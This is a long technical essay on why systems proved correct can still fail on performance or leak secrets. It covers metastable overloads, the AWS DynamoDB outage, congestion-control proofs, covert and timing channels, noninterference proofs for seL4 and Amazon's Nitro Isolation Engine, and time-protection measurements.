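A metastable failure is an overload that persists after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, introduced a general framework for such failures. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew the problem well.

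In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and added a case from inside Twitter. They found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. At Twitter, garbage collection caused the failure. A longer queue meant more data in memory for the collector to process, which slowed the server and lengthened the queue further. Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement. The numbers also do not show how common such failures are overall.

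Huang and colleagues also proved that a system like the example always recovers once the trigger is gone if normal demand is below the server's capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. Here the limit is 1,000 / 4 = 250 requests a second, because below that rate the server can keep up even if every request leads to four attempts. But a company that stayed below this limit would leave three quarters of its capacity idle, so most accept the risk. They may take a similar risk with a cache. If the cache answers 90% of requests, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000, but if the cache fails, the database gets ten times what it can handle.

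The rule is cautious, and a system may recover at much higher demand. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second, with a normal demand of 9.5 and up to three retries. After a 200-second surge, the queue was still full 600 seconds later. The rule guarantees recovery only below 2.5 requests a second, but reducing demand to 8 was enough in the simulation.

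The maximum queue length also affects whether a server recovers from a surge. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar simulation of a server with a capacity of 10 requests per second, a demand of 5 per second and a timeout of 5 seconds. The server never recovered when the queue had room for 150 requests, but it did when the queue had room for 35. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to process, so any request that enters it should receive a reply before the timeout, whereas a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds.

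### Inputs that make correct code slow

In the first example, each request took the server one millisecond. If one request a second took 200 milliseconds instead, the server would have time for only 800 others each second, and a demand of 900 would overload it even if the number of requests had not risen. An attacker who knows which inputs are slow can therefore overload the server with very few requests.

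A standard example is the hash table, a data structure that uses a formula to assign keys to numbered buckets. Looking up a key is fast as long as each bucket contains only a few keys. But if someone chooses 10,000 keys that all belong in the same bucket, the program must compare each new key with all the earlier ones, and inserting them all takes about 50 million comparisons. The table still returns the right answers, so a proof of functional correctness does not reveal the problem.

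Adding a counter to the model makes it possible to prove a bound on running time. In Hoare's program for dividing x by y, let c start at 0 and go up by 1 with each subtraction. The quotient q changes in the same way, so c always equals q, and the program makes at most x / y subtractions. If x is 1,000,000 and y is at least 1, the worst case is y = 1, which takes a million subtractions. The proof does not make the program faster, but the engineer can see from it the need to limit x or choose a better algorithm.

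For a hash table with n keys, the same method gives a bound of n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, because it must cover every possible set of keys. Some balanced search trees need at most about 20 comparisons for each of the 10,000 keys, or 200,000 in total. Another solution is to add a secret random number to the hash table's formula, so that an attacker cannot predict which keys will collide. The table is then fast with high probability, but only while the number stays secret. All these bounds are in steps, and converting them to seconds requires a worst-case execution time (WCET) for each step.

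### Amazon's outage of October 2025

The outage began late on 19 October 2025 with a fault in the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, an unusual delay exposed the fault.

One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan for the addresses behind DynamoDB's name. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply these plans to DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

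That night one Enactor made this check and then ran into long delays while updating the directory. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them and began to delete very old ones. The slow Enactor then replaced the new plan with its own old plan, which the second Enactor's clean-up deleted. This left DynamoDB's main entry in the directory without any addresses. The automatic system could not repair the entry, so engineers had to do it by hand.

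This is the same kind of fault as in the lease example, where program A checked its clock, could not run for 12 seconds and then overwrote B's data. A token would probably have helped here too. If the directory had rejected any plan older than the newest it had seen, the late update would have failed. An untimed model could have revealed the fault if it treated the check and the update as separate steps.

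A second failure followed at EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. Its management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they began limiting incoming work and restarting some machines, and by 5:28 all the leases were back. Further backlogs and failed health checks kept some services disrupted until the afternoon.

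AWS does not call the EC2 failure metastable, but it fits the definition because the overload lasted about three hours after DynamoDB had recovered. The failure would have been harder to find with an untimed model. Such a model lets timeouts fire at any moment, so it includes a run in which every attempt times out. But proofs of liveness usually exclude such runs by assuming that an action that keeps being possible eventually happens. That assumption is reasonable for occasional bad luck, but here it would have hidden the failure.

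### Statistics from formal models

TLC, the model checker for Lamport's specification language TLA+, can also generate random runs of a model and collect statistics on them. In *Obtaining statistical properties through modeling and simulation*, Vanlightly used this feature to study an algorithm that divides message queues evenly among several applications. Every 30 seconds, each application checks whether it has too many queues and, if so, gives some up. A liveness check can show that the applications eventually reach a balance, but not how long they take. With 20 applications and 20 queues, the slowest 1% of runs needed about 37 rounds, or 18 minutes.

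The TLA+ results were almost identical to those from a short Python program. But by default TLC stops each run after 100 steps, which cuts off the slowest runs, and other settings can also distort the results without warning. Vanlightly would start with Python if only the statistics mattered.

In the 2025 talk *Are We Serious About Using TLA+ For Statistical Properties?*, Davis proposed building such features into TLA+ properly. Probabilities and costs would go into a separate file, so that engineers could use the same model to check correctness and performance. One example came from FizzBee, a newer modelling language that already works this way. A lookup finds its data in a cache 20% of the time and takes 10 milliseconds; otherwise it has to query a database. FizzBee calculates an average of 84.4 milliseconds, so a lookup that misses the cache must take 103 milliseconds. Although the average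 is below 100 milliseconds, only 20% of lookups finish within that time, far short of the 99% target.

Statistics from random runs are estimates that depend on the probabilities in the model. If each attempt in the retry example has a 1% chance of timing out, independently of the others, the model predicts about 909 attempts a second, with only one request in 100 million failing all four times. In a real overload, one long queue makes all the attempts time out together, and the model has to include the queue to predict this.

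The monitoring company Datadog used both kinds of model for a new message service called Courier. In *How we use formal modeling, lightweight simulations, and chaos testing* (2024), Parthiban, Nalla and Wat-Kim report that TLC explored 5.5 million states of the design without finding a lost message. A separate simulation predicted how many messages Courier could handle as its database machines failed. When the team later switched off machines in a test system, the results were very similar to the simulation's.

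Performance tests then revealed a problem that neither model had shown. The database stored messages by time of arrival, so all new ones went to the same machine and overloaded it. The team changed the design and ran TLC again, which then found a run in which a message was never delivered because a new component might not run before the receiver gave up. In practice the component runs every three seconds, so the team accepted the result and decided that a message safely in storage should not count as lost. Parthiban and colleagues stress that neither the model nor the simulation shows that the code matches the design.

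### Predicting and preventing metastable failures

Alvaro and colleagues model a server as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed rate for each possible change from one to another. Each state contains only two numbers, the count of requests in the system and the count of failed requests waiting to be retried. The model is simple enough to map the states where the queue tends to shrink and those where it tends to grow, and to calculate the average time to recover. But it leaves out individual timers, so the team had to adjust it to match simulations, for example by changing the timeout from 9 seconds to 10.54.

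Isaacs and colleagues use the Markov chain only to find settings that look dangerous. They then check those settings with a detailed simulation, an emulator that runs on real infrastructure, and finally a stress test of the actual service. The Markov chain takes seconds, while the stress test can take hours or more. In one comparison, the share of retries after the surge was 20% higher in the emulator than in the simulation. The team warns that a service may still fail because of factors outside their models.

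In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead prove conditions under which such failures cannot happen. They give each component a number that measures how far it is from a good state. For a server, this could be how many requests it has beyond what it can process in the next step. A component's actions never increase its own number, but they may increase another's. For example, clients that retry add to the server's queue, and a server busy with old retries leaves the clients' new requests unanswered.

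The theorem applies to systems in which each component can recover once the components that affect it have recovered. If such a system keeps leaving its good states under normal demand, it must contain a cycle in which each component can push the next away from recovery, or at least hold it back. A designer who finds no such cycle has therefore ruled out metastable failures, at least in the model. A cycle does not always lead to failure. In the retry example, the server can prevent failure by handling original requests before retries, or clients can prevent it by waiting longer after each failed attempt.

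Farahbakhsh and colleagues define failure in ordinary temporal logic, without probabilities, so the usual methods can handle this kind of overload if the model includes queues and capacity. They have applied their own methods only to models so far, including one of a real incident at a gaming platform, where the number of active servers kept going up and down.

### Worst-case proofs for networks

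Congestion control, which sets how fast a sender transmits, is a good test for proofs about performance because nobody knows the probabilities of delays across the whole internet. *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) avoids probabilities. In its tool, CCAC, the network may delay packets in any pattern up to a fixed limit. An automated prover searches for a pattern that makes the algorithm perform badly, or proves that none exists. The team had to restrict its first models because they allowed network behaviour that no algorithm could handle.

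CCAC found problems even in the classic method, which slowly increases the amount of data in transit and halves it when packets are lost. A burst of packets could make the method halve this amount twice in quick succession, leaving half of the link's capacity unused. CCAC proved that Copa, a newer algorithm, always uses at least 50% of the link's capacity if only one part of the network causes irregular delays. If several parts do, utilization can fall almost to zero. CCAC also found a case in which Google's BBR algorithm failed to detect free capacity. Arun writes in *"Solving" Congestion Control* that Meta now uses the resulting fix for most of its user-facing traffic.

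These proofs cover a single connection over a limited number of steps, on a link with a constant rate that never reorders packets. Induction can extend some of them to longer periods. *CC-Fuzz* (2022) objects that such methods examine theoretical models and may miss bugs in real implementations, and that they become impractical with more detailed models or longer periods. Arun and others have since studied several connections at once. They proved that on common internet paths, every algorithm that had been designed to keep delays within a limit could leave one connection with almost no capacity.

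Performance contracts address the work done by the code itself. *Performance Contracts for Software Network Functions* (Iyer, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2019) presents Bolt, a tool that analyses programs such as routers and load balancers and derives upper bounds on their work, including for hostile traffic. Iyer and colleagues report that, for four such programs, the bounds on instructions and memory accesses were at most 7% above the actual counts. *Performance Interfaces for Network Functions* presents a later tool that extracts descriptions of performance automatically and was tried on 12 programs.

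A contract of this kind can reveal an input that makes a router do a hundred times the usual work. It does not predict how long packets wait in a queue, because that also depends on how many arrive. Bolt can also estimate processor cycles, but it needs a model of the hardware to do so, as a WCET tool does.

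## Why can a system proved correct still leak information?

A proof of functional correctness shows that each run of a system, taken separately, follows the specification. To find out whether a secret is safe, we have to compare runs in which the secret differs, and two correct runs can still look different to an outsider. For example, a program on an overloaded server can measure the delay and infer that other programs are busy. If their work depends on a secret, the delay may also reveal something about the secret.

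### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson's 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* is about a customer who gives private data to a service program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this restriction confinement and listed ways a program could escape it.

A program can leak data to its owner in obvious ways, such as writing the data to a file the owner can read or sending the owner a message. Ordinary access rules can forbid both. The program can also use mechanisms that nobody built for this purpose. If it charges for its work, it can encode data in the amount of the bill. If the system refuses to open a file that another program is using, the owner can find out whether the program has a certain file open. The program can also vary how much it computes and uses the disk, which changes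 the speed of other programs running at the same time.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for routes like the last one, which are not meant to carry information at all. Later authors use it more broadly, and the file lock now counts as one too.

A program can leak information deliberately through a covert channel or accidentally through a side channel. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) describes the deliberate case as a Trojan that signals to a spy. In a side channel, the program that leaks is an innocent victim instead of a Trojan. A proof that no program can signal to the spy covers both cases.

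Lampson proposed letting the customer, not the service, determine everything the service puts into such a channel. For example, the customer could fix the bill in advance. To hide the service's effect on other programs, the system might have to slow the service down or add pointless disk accesses. Lampson expected this to be inefficient and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might accept a limit on how much information the channel can carry.

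### Storage channels and timing channels

AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives a simple example of a timing channel. A program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one. It always gives the correct answer, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins with the right characters. A functional specification of this program requires only that it accept the right password and reject all others. A storage channel, such as Lampson's file lock, does appear in a functional specification, because the result of opening a file depends on what another program has done.

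The difference between storage channels and timing channels shaped the US government's security standards. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, published by the Department of Defense in 1983 and usually called the Orange Book, sorted systems into classes. Class B2 required developers to search for storage channels, and B3 extended the search to timing channels. The highest class, A1, required formal analysis of covert channels but accepted informal techniques for finding timing channels, which a formal method cannot find in a specification that omits durations.

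Developers also had to estimate the capacity of each channel they found. The Orange Book classed 100 bits a second as high and less than 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings. A channel of 1 bit a second can leak a 128-bit key in about two minutes, so whether that rate is acceptable depends on the secret.

In *An Analysis of Covert Timing Channels* (1991), John Wray of Digital Equipment Corporation objected that storage and timing channels overlap. In one of his examples, two programs share a disk whose arm has to move to the requested data. If one program has two requests outstanding, the order in which they finish may depend on where the other program left the arm. This looks like a storage channel because the first program reads only the order of its results and no clock, but it is also a timing channel because that order depends on how long the arm takes to move.

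Wray argued that any series of events can serve as a clock if a program can compare it with another series, so removing a program's access to the system clock is not enough to close timing channels. Knowing that a proof covers "storage channels" also helps little unless one knows which events the model includes. For example, a disk model that always returned results in the order requested would contain no channel.

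### Noninterference as a comparison of two runs

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982. If security domain A has a secret that domain B must not learn, noninterference requires that nothing B observes depends on that secret. To check this, we compare two runs of the same number of steps, starting from states that look the same to B but contain different secrets. B must see the same things in both runs, for every possible pair of secrets and every program that A and B might run.

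The ticket dispenser from the beginning shows how a correct system can fail this test. Suppose A and B share the dispenser, the next ticket is number 7, and A takes a ticket only if its secret bit is 1. B then takes a ticket and gets 7 if the bit is 0 or 8 if it is 1. Both runs follow the specification, yet B learns the bit, even without a clock. If each domain has its own dispenser, B gets 7 in both runs.

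Proofs of noninterference usually go one step at a time. The notation s ~B t means that the states s and t agree on everything B can observe. The proof must establish an unwinding condition, a one-step requirement that if s ~B t, and the system can step from s to s′ and from t to t′, then s′ ~B t′. By induction, two runs that start in such states look the same to B after any number of steps. With the shared dispenser, the next ticket number must count as observable by B, because B can learn it by taking a ticket. The condition then fails when A takes a ticket in one run but not in the other.

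How much the theorem guarantees depends on the relation ~B. If ~B compares memory contents and results but not times, a system can satisfy noninterference while B still learns about A's activity by measuring how long operations take.

Researchers have proved properties of this kind for many systems. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) lists machine-checked proofs for a simple Arm separation kernel (a kernel whose main job is to keep domains apart), a model of the Linux hypervisor KVM, a conference management system and seL4.

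### Why refinement can destroy secrecy

Refinement preserves any property that can be written as a Hoare triple, but it does not preserve noninterference in general. Suppose a specification lets an operation return any integer. B calls the operation in two runs, one where A's secret is 5 and one where it is 9. The specification allows the same set of results in both runs, so the secret seems safe if we compare these sets.

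Now suppose the code returns A's secret to B, and the secret is 5 in one run and 9 in the other. Both are integers, so the code refines the specification, but B learns the secret. The leak is possible because the specification allows any integer, and the code uses the secret to choose one.

File-system specifications that allow a "no space" error at any time also allow implementations that leak information. An implementation could return the error whenever another user's secret bit is 1 and still be proved to refine the specification.

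A stricter definition of noninterference solves the problem by requiring every possible outcome of one run to look the same to B as every possible outcome of the other. The specification "return any integer" fails, because one run may return 3 and the other 7. If a specification passes, so does any refinement of it, because the refinement allows only outcomes that the specification allows, and those already match. The drawback is that the specification may not leave open any choice whose result B can see. It can still leave open choices whose results no domain ever observes.

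When a proof is built in layers, each layer's specification can hide a leak in the layers below it. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) prevent this with what they call security-preserving layers, which divide the proof into parts without hiding such leaks.

### Leaks from a shared pool

Suppose domains A and B now share the earlier disk of 100 blocks. To exclude file systems that always fail, we required an append to succeed whenever fewer than 100 blocks are in use. A's files take up 60 blocks if its secret bit is 1 and 10 blocks if it is 0, and B then tries to append 50 blocks, one at a time. All 50 appends succeed if the bit is 0, but if it is 1, the first 40 succeed and the next fails.

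The useful clause therefore makes the leak unavoidable. An implementation of the looser specification might leak, depending on how it chose between "ok" and "no space", but every correct implementation of the exact specification leaks, because B's result has to depend on how many blocks A uses.

A quota for each domain removes the leak. If A and B may each use 50 blocks, B's append must succeed exactly when B has used fewer than 50, whatever A does. Quotas can waste space, since B cannot use more than 50 blocks even if A's half of the disk is empty.

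In *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs* (2016), Costanzo, Shao and Gu used this solution for memory in mCertiKOS, a version of Yale's CertiKOS kernel. Each process has a quota of memory pages, so whether it gets a page it requests depends on its own usage and not on that of other processes. Process numbers posed a problem similar to the shared dispenser. If the kernel gives every new process the next free number, a process that starts another can tell how many have been started elsewhere. In mCertiKOS, each process instead has its own range of numbers for the processes it starts. The proof extends from the specification down to assembly code.

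Flaws like these are in the design of the interface, so designers can look for them before anyone writes the code. *Nickel* (2018), by Helgi Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues at the University of Washington, presents a framework for this. The designer supplies a specification of the interface and a policy stating which domains may send information to which others. Nickel uses Z3, an automated prover, to check the unwinding conditions. If a condition fails, Z3 produces a counterexample, which for the dispenser would be a pair of states and a call to *take*.

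Nickel's developers used it to design and verify a new kernel, NiStar, and to reproduce known covert channels in ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems in aircraft. Nickel can also check that an implementation preserves the noninterference of its interface. However, Nickel analyses only what the interface specification describes, so it does not find leaks through execution time.

### The 2013 proof for seL4

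The seL4 kernel avoids many leaks of this kind by having programs supply the memory for kernel objects, so a domain's thread records and page tables can lie in that domain's own share of memory. Heiser (2016) described this as partitioning kernel data like user data, which makes it possible to prove the kernel free of storage channels.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, proved information flow enforcement for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. They assumed that all programs are malicious, work together and know everything about the system except the private contents of other domains. The theorem applies to a single-processor system after a trusted program has divided it into domains.

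The policy may allow information to flow in one direction only. For instance, B may be able to read a page of A's memory and receive notifications from A, while A must learn nothing about B. The unwinding condition for a domain p then considers two states that agree on three things:

- what p can observe
- the scheduler's own data, such as which domain is running and how many timer ticks it has left
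- what the running domain can observe, if the policy lets that domain send information to p

After one step from each state, p must still observe the same things. If the policy does not let the running domain send anything to p, the earlier integrity proof shows that the step changes nothing p can observe. Most of the work went into the case where the policy does allow it, and notifications were among the hardest parts. When A sends a notification, the kernel has to check whether a thread in B is waiting for it. The team proved that the call affects A the same way in every situation, so A cannot tell whether a thread was waiting.

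They proved this for the abstract specification, using the strict form of noninterference, and then carried the proof over to the C code by refinement. To do this, they first had to make the specification deterministic wherever programs could see the result, by adding the data that the C code used to make its choices. That change and the repairs to older proofs took about 23 person-months, almost as much as the 26 spent on the information-flow proof itself.

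The original scheduler also had to change because, under strict priorities, a busy thread in A can keep B from running, and B can notice. The new scheduler gives the domains fixed time slices in a fixed order and applies priorities only within a domain. Suppose A always gets three ticks and B then gets two. If A has nothing to do, the processor sits idle for three ticks, so B's turn starts at the same tick as it would if A were busy. This avoids a leak but wastes processor time, just as quotas can waste memory.

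Apart from this scheduler and one minor simplification, the C code stayed as it was. But the proof revealed features that domains must not use across their boundaries, and one of these surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so if domain A gives up its permission, the effect depends on whether domain B still has one. The solution was to store an extra copy of every such permission where no domain can reach it, so that A's copy is never the last. This makes connections between domains permanent. Messages for which the sender waits also carry information both ways, so the policy has to allow both directions wherever two domains exchange them.

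The theorem covers the memory and registers that programs can use, and the kernel's own memory. If the kernel let its internal data influence what a domain can observe, this would appear in the specification as a visible choice, and the proof would fail. For example, the Arm version of the kernel keeps one page of memory that all threads share and rewrites it for the next thread, so the team had to prove that nothing from the previous domain remains in that page.

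The model represents time only as a sequence of timer ticks, which every domain is allowed to observe. During a long operation, the kernel passes preemption points, and in the model each one advances a counter. The number of points can depend on the data the kernel is processing, so the counter could have revealed something about that data. Murray and colleagues solved this by treating everything a domain does between two ticks as a single step, because no other domain can read the counter before the next tick. The model therefore does not represent how long anything takes within a tick.

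The kernel had at least two kinds of timing channel. Domains that share a cache or device can affect each other's speed. A domain can also overrun its time slice by making a system call just before the end, because the kernel cannot switch domains until it finishes the call or reaches a preemption point. The next domain then starts late, and the previous one can influence how late.

Murray and colleagues suggested that the kernel could avoid the overrun by refusing system calls near the end of each slice. It would have to start refusing them at least one worst-case execution time before the switch, or about 1.6 milliseconds using the 2011 bound for a kernel that allows all calls. They left both problems to engineers who know how a particular system will be used, because the defences reduce performance. They also doubted that anyone could remove timing channels completely on ordinary hardware.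 Research on time protection has since tried to close such channels in the operating system.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

A hypervisor lets several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, share one physical computer. In a cloud service, these machines often belong to different customers. In December 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a verified component that keeps virtual machines apart on AWS servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. The component controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. The rest of the hypervisor sits above it, has to go through it, and cannot read customers' data directly. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists the component's launch under 2026, and *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) announced that it was generally available on all Graviton5-based instances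 (rented virtual machines).

The component is written in Rust, and its designers planned for verification from the start. They restricted themselves to a subset of the language that they could model in Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker also used for seL4. According to Mulligan, the models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines and established three main results:

- Functional correctness: operations behave as specified, always finish, and cause no memory errors or other run-time errors.
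- Confidentiality: if two states look the same to an observer, they still look the same after each operation, except for information that a virtual machine is permitted to release.
- Integrity: operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another.

The team used two other tools, Iris and Verus, to verify the locks and similar mechanisms that coordinate simultaneous operations.

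The confidentiality result is a form of noninterference, and how much it guarantees depends on how the permitted releases and the observer are defined. Some releases are necessary, because a virtual machine has to be able to pass data out when it asks for something, but too generous a list would let secrets through without violating the theorem. Secrecy also holds "with respect to a definition of an observer", according to the summary of a 2026 tutorial at the programming-languages conference PLDI. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues call this definition expansive and describe the observer as monitoring system actions.

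By the time of that talk, the models and proofs had grown to about 330,000 lines. Mulligan had written that the component behaves as specified "for all operations". Chong and colleagues use the same phrase but then list what the proofs cover so far, including the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and part of the code that handles faults. The proofs do not yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices, such as network cards. Saidi likewise claims isolation only for any sequence of events that the verification covers, meaning the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine.

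Saidi assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct and refers to a whitepaper for the details. Execution time does not come up in the announcement, in Mulligan's message or in the abstract by Chong and colleagues. They do report a proof that the verified operations always finish, but an operation can always finish and still take longer for one secret than for another. Nothing in these descriptions supports reading the confidentiality theorem as a guarantee against timing channels.

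Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". Li and colleagues had verified the core of a modified KVM in 2021, so the claim depends on Amazon's component being in commercial use. Wilson compares the proof's rigour with that of seL4. The methods are similar, but anyone can read seL4's code, proofs and assumptions, while Amazon has so far only announced plans to let third parties inspect its code and proofs. AutoCorrode, the supporting library for reasoning about Rust, is open source.

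### Amazon's rule against sharing processor cores

Amazon's main defence against timing channels predates the proof and is separate from it. AWS states that virtual machines belonging to different customers never run on the same processor core at the same time. Each core normally has its own level 1 and level 2 caches, the smallest and fastest, so customers do not share these either. According to AWS, most side-channel attacks on processors so far needed a shared core and targeted the level 1 cache. Others, including some discovered after Spectre, needed to switch rapidly between programs on one core.

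For most instance types, the hypervisor reserves cores and memory for each instance until it shuts down. A *c5.4xlarge* instance, for example, gets eight cores and 32 GiB. No other customer's program uses those cores, and no two instances share a page of memory. This is another quota, and it also wastes capacity, since a reserved core does nothing while its customer is idle.

The rule has exceptions. Several A1 instances share a level 2 cache, which on that type is the last cache before main memory. On other types, instances of some sizes share parts of the larger level 3 cache, though AWS says not simultaneously. Customers can avoid this sharing by choosing a size that uses all the cores attached to one level 3 cache.

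Cheaper "burstable" instances, meant for programs that are idle most of the time, may use the same core one after another. At each switch, the hypervisor removes what the previous instance left in the core, and it may also move an instance to a different core.

The rule works without any model of time, because a program cannot affect the contents of a cache it never uses. But it covers only the parts of the machine that customers do not share, and the evidence for it is AWS's own description, not a theorem. Customers who do not want to rely on it can use AWS instances on physical machines that no other customer uses at the same time.

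## How far has seL4's protection against timing channels been proved?

On smaller computers, security domains often have to take turns on one core, and each domain finds the caches as the previous one left them. Time protection is a set of operating-system mechanisms that stop one domain's activity from affecting another's timing. Ge, Yarom and colleagues at Trustworthy Systems built these mechanisms into an experimental version of seL4 and described them in *Time Protection* (2019). Researchers have since proved that such mechanisms work in a general model of an operating system, but they have not finished the proof for seL4 itself.

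### How time protection works

Suppose domains A and B take turns running for 10 milliseconds each, and B must not learn A's secret. While A runs, it pushes some of B's data out of the caches, which slows B down on its next turn. If the amount of data A uses depends on the secret, B can learn something about the secret by timing its own work.

Time protection divides each shared piece of hardware between the domains or resets it whenever the processor switches domains. It divides the large caches outside the core by page colouring. Data from a given address can go into only a few places in a cache, so the kernel can control where a domain's data is cached by choosing which pages of memory the domain gets. Pages that compete for the same places have the same colour. A cache of size S has S / (w × P) colours, where w is the number of places available to each address and P is the page size.

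One processor in the study had a 1 MB level 2 cache with 16 places for each address. With 4 kB pages, that gives 1,024 / (16 × 4) = 16 colours. If A and B get eight colours each, A can never push B's data out of this cache. But B can use only half the cache, even when A is idle.

Colouring cannot divide the level 1 caches inside the core between domains. With 4 kB pages, a 32 kB cache with eight places for each address has only 32 / (8 × 4) = 1 colour. The kernel instead flushes these caches, returning them to a fixed state, at every domain switch. It also flushes other on-core state, such as the branch predictors, which guess which instructions a program will execute next.

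Flushing can itself leak information, because the kernel has to write modified data back to memory before emptying a cache, and this takes longer if A has modified a lot. The kernel therefore pads the switch to its worst-case execution time (WCET). For example, if a switch can take 20 to 50 microseconds, the kernel might always wait until 60 microseconds after the timer interrupt that ended A's turn.

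The kernel's own code also occupies the caches. If A makes a system call, the code for that call may still be in the level 2 cache when B makes the same call, so B's call runs faster. Ge and colleagues solved this by giving each domain its own copy of the kernel's code, stack and almost all of its global data, in memory of the domain's own colours. Thread records and page tables needed no extra work, because seL4 already keeps them in memory that the domain supplies.

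Finally, A could start a device that interrupts the processor during B's turn and takes time away from B. The kernel prevents this by accepting only the current domain's interrupts and the timer interrupt that ends each turn. The 2013 confidentiality proof, by contrast, holds only for systems that don't use device interrupts.

A switch from A to B then works as follows:

1. The timer interrupt ends A's turn.
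2. The kernel blocks A's interrupts, changes to B's thread and B's copy of the kernel, and allows B's interrupts.
3. It flushes the on-core state.
4. It reads the small amount of data that all kernel copies still share, so that this data is in the cache whatever A did.
5. It waits until the fixed time and lets B run.

### Results on Intel and Arm processors

The team measured how much B could learn from each signal A sent, in millibits (thousandths of a bit). Random variation makes even a channel that carries no information appear to leak a little, so the team also calculated a noise limit for each measurement, above which a result suggests a real leak.

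| Processor and source of the leak | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, level 1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intel, kernel code | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Intel, level 2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Arm, level 1 data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, level 2 cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Arm, duration of the switch | 1,400 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

In the kernel-code test, the unprotected system already used colouring for the programs' memory but still leaked 790 millibits, so the kernel needs separate copies too. The 0.6 millibits that remained with protection is above the noise limit, but Ge and colleagues treat any channel below 1 millibit as closed or negligible.

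The level 2 cache on the Intel processor is the clear failure. Colouring should have closed this channel, but 50.5 millibits remained. The team suspected the data prefetcher, which uses earlier accesses to predict what data a program will need soon and loads it in advance. The kernel had no way to clear the prefetcher's record of those accesses. With the prefetcher switched off, the leak fell to 6.4 millibits, still above the noise limit of 4.1.

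The Intel processor also had no usable instruction for flushing only the level 1 caches. The kernel had to push out their contents by reading a block of memory as large as the data cache and following a chain of jumps through another block. This relies on assumptions about the order in which the processor replaces cached data, which Intel does not document. In a 2026 abstract, Sison reports that the Intel processor and two Arm processors the group tested all lacked instructions to flush many parts of the on-core state. Some of those parts could not be switched off either, so no kernel can close every timing channel on such hardware.

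The slowdown was fairly small. A protected switch took about 30 microseconds on the Intel processor, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn, compared with less than 1 microsecond without protection and 271 microseconds for flushing all the caches. When the team gave each benchmark program half the colours, most slowed by less than 2% on Intel and less than 1% on Arm, though one slowed by 6.5% on Arm. Some programs ran faster with protection when they shared the processor with a program that used the caches heavily, because that program could no longer push out their data.

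### An instruction that resets the core

RISC-V is an open instruction-set architecture, so researchers can add the instructions that Intel and Arm processors lack. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposed *fence.t*, a "temporal fence" that prevents anything that happened before it from affecting the timing of later instructions. It covers only on-core state, since the kernel can partition the rest.

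It turned out to be difficult to decide what the instruction should reset. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, compared three versions on CVA6, the open-source processor that Sillitoe and colleagues are now analysing for seL4's WCET:

- The first version reset the caches, the address translation buffers and the branch predictors. The level 1 data cache still leaked 10.7 millibits, against a noise limit of 1.6. One reason was that the cache uses a pseudo-random number generator to choose which data to replace, and this generator kept its state.
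- The second also reset the generator and other small components that the team had identified by hand. This closed most channels, but one leak came back in some measurements, in one case at 248 millibits. The reset signal reached different parts of the processor at different times, so information could survive in one part and flow back into another.
- The third reset everything in the core except the state that the ISA defines, such as the registers a program uses.

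The third version, called Microreset, was the only one that reliably closed the channels. Nine of ten measurements were no higher than the noise limit, and the tenth was 13.5 millibits against a limit of 13.4. Microreset also makes mistakes easier to notice. If an engineer forgets to exempt a register from it, programs lose data and soon produce wrong results, whereas forgetting to list a component in either of the first two versions makes the processor leak silently.

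The same experiments show why padding matters. Without protection, B could learn 1.3 bits from the time between its turns. Using *fence.t* without padding raised this to 7.3 bits, close to the maximum of 8 here, because the flush took longer the more data A had modified. With padding, the leak fell to 1.4 millibits, below the noise limit of 1.6 millibits.

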